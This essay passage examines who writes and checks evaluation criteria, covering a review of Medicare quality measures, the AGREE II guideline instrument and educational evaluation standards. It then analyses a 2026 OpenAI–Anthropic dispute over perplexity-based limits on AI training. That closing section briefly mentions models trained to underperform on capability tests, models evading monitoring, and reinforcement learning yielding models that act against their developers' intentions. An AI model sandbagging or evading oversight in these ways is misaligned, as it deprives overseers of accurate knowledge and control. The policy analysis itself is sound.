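Institutions that check criteria usually decide who sits on a panel and what the panel must consider. In 2018 the American College of Physicians published a review of 86 quality measures that were applicable to outpatient general internal medicine and that Medicare used in setting doctors' pay. A committee rated each measure using a method developed by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, to combine expert opinion with published evidence. It considered whether the measure concerned something important, whether the care was appropriate, how good the clinical evidence was, how precisely the measure defined the patients and care it counted, and whether doctors could feasibly use it.

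| Committee's rating | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 32 | 37% |
| Not valid | 30 | 35% |
| Uncertain | 24 | 28% |

The committee judged that 19 of the 30 invalid measures had too little evidence behind them, a problem that more accurate auditing would not have fixed. Earlier experts had developed and approved the measures, so the review is also a reason not to rely on the first expert panel alone.

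The college represents specialists in internal medicine, whose pay partly depended on the measures, so they stood to gain if Medicare dropped the ones they found burdensome. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because the committee gave reasons an outsider could check, such as a lack of trials, and still approved 32 measures. But patients might have given more weight to some kinds of care than the doctors who had to document them, and we can't tell from the ratings how patients would have voted.

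*AGREE II*, an instrument that an international group of researchers published in 2010 to assess clinical guidelines, covers representation directly. At least two appraisers rate each guideline from 1 to 7 on 23 items in six domains. One item is whether the guideline's developers sought the views and preferences of patients and the public. Two others are whether the funder influenced the guideline and whether the developers recorded and dealt with their competing interests.

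Each domain gets a percentage:

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{total of ratings} - \text{lowest possible total}}{\text{highest possible total} - \text{lowest possible total}}$$

The domain for stakeholder involvement has three items. Suppose two appraisers rate a guideline whose developers barely consulted any patients:

| Item | First appraiser | Second appraiser |
|---|---|---|
| The group included all relevant professions | 6 | 7 |
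| The group sought patients' and the public's views | 1 | 2 |
| The guideline clearly defines who should use it | 7 | 6 |

The ratings total 29 out of a possible range of 6 to 42, so the guideline scores (29 − 6)/(42 − 6), or 64%, for involving stakeholders. Points for professional membership partly make up for ignoring patients, so an instrument for checking criteria can have the same fault as an ordinary rubric. AGREE II's instructions wisely advise against combining the six domains into one score, but high ratings can still offset low ones within a domain.

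AGREE II also mainly assesses how people developed and reported a guideline. A committee could consult patients, declare every interest, search the evidence properly and still recommend the wrong dose. Some of the same researchers later produced a companion instrument, AGREE-REX, which assesses the recommendations themselves, including whose values they reflect.

The Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation wrote standards for evaluations of any programme. Stufflebeam led the committee when it published the first edition in 1981, and it revised the standards in 1994 and 2011. The current edition has 30 standards in five groups: utility, feasibility, propriety, accuracy and accountability. Under these standards, evaluators should pay attention to everyone the evaluation affects, state the values behind their judgments, and deal openly with conflicts of interest. The accountability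 standards require evaluators to document their work, check it against the standards, and encourage outsiders to check it too.

The standards require meta-evaluation, and the committee has applied something like it to its own work by revising them. This is mutual correction in practice, with no final authority. But professional and educational organisations appoint the committee's members, who understand evaluation well and also work in the field that the standards govern. A pupil or parent whose interests an evaluation neglected would have to persuade these members.

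A four-line rubric doesn't need such elaborate procedures, but an advice service could still publish who wrote its criteria, which tenants it consulted and whether anyone gains when more letters pass. If the company that sells the letter-writing system also wrote the rubric, readers would have good reason to ask for another check.

### A speed limit for AI

A dispute between two AI companies in late 2026 raises all of these questions about a single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers track their progress with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026,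 *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Developers measure the loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

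Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says nobody may be testing for them yet. A limit on perplexity doesn't require anyone to foresee what the next model will be able to do. This is a serious advantage over a list of dangerous abilities, which would be incomplete for the same reason as any other list of criteria.

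Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

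| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound, which is what a safety limit needs.

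The other two drawbacks concern what companies would do once the limit applied. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. This is the reverse of ordinary reward hacking, because a company near the limit wants a bad score. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

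In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how fast capability rose among models with the same perplexity. It rose 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

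Half would still be a large reduction, and Ivanov points out that it might even be the right amount. But he doubts how well the estimate would apply to the leading companies under a limit, when they could improve only through other kinds of training. Goodhart's law supports his doubt. The 52% comes from a period when nobody had a reason to keep perplexity high, and companies would put much more effort into the other methods once they had one.

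Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second appears close to Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. The companies would also have to test on the same text, which they don't yet do.

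Perplexity is still useful because it would detect improvements in efficiency that computing power, an older proxy for capability, misses. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says perplexity misses "at least half the picture" but still welcomes it as one measure among several. Pachocki also proposed combining it with other measurements, so Kaplan's figures refute a limit based on perplexity alone more clearly than they refute Pachocki's proposal.

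Kaplan would also measure how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but somebody has to choose the tests, which is the problem Pachocki was trying to avoid. Kaplan's case against perplexity relies on a capability index, and an index can mislead too. Epoch found that two models that tied on its index did unequally well on Epoch's own work. A company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. The best argument for using both companies' proposals is that a company would probably find it harder to game several different measures at once.

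Both proposals come from companies that the limits would restrict. Each company has the expertise to propose a measure, and each published data that could help its competitors, but each also has a commercial interest in where the limit falls. Kaplan's criticisms may be right even if his employer benefits from them, and outsiders can check many of them. But that doesn't entitle either company to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

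Kaplan's answer includes outside auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Much depends on the terms of such arrangements. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason is understandable, especially if the information would speed up its rivals, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most because they can't examine the evidence.

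Even a perfect measure would not settle when to lift the limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for the current method of monitoring models, which relies on reading their written reasoning. Somebody would have to write criteria for an adequate replacement and judge whether a new method met them. Pachocki wants an industry standard, so unless governments or the public get a formal role, the companies waiting to train the next model would make that decision.
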